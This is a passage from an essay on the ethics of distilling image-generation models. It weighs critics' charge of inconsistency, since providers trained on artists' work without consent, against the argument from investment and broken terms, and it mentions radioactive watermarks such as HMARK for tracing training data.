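Critics of Midjourney's ban pointed out that both companies had trained their own generators on pictures from the web without asking the people who made them. On this view, a provider that took artists' work without consent has no standing to complain when a rival takes its outputs, especially if the rival paid for them. Some go further and see distillation as a benefit, because it spreads abilities that a few companies would otherwise control. Echo-4o, for example, gave the public a model that follows complex prompts better.

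The opposing argument is that companies have less reason to pay for the original if a rival can acquire much of a service's ability for a few tens of thousands of dollars. Wang and colleagues treat that ability as valuable intellectual property because it is expensive to build. Meintz and colleagues describe training on another model's pictures as a way to avoid the costs of collecting data.

The two sides partly disagree about what would make distillation wrong. If the wrong is breaking an agreement, a customer who accepted the terms and trained a rival model has done wrong, but somebody who used a public dataset of the model's outputs may not have. If the wrong is profiting from another's investment without permission, using the public dataset is wrong too, but so is a provider's training on artists' pictures without permission. The charge of inconsistency is therefore a strong objection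 to providers that rely on the argument from investment. It is a weaker objection to a complaint about broken terms, because most artists whose pictures ended up in training sets had no contract with the provider. Nor does it show that copying is harmless, since a provider that wronged artists can still be wronged by those who copy its model.

A provider could use a radioactive watermark to show that a rival trained on its outputs, and an illustrator could use the same kind of watermark to show that the provider trained on her drawings. Li and colleagues designed HMARK for owners of images, and they mention artists' lawsuits against Stability AI as part of their motivation.
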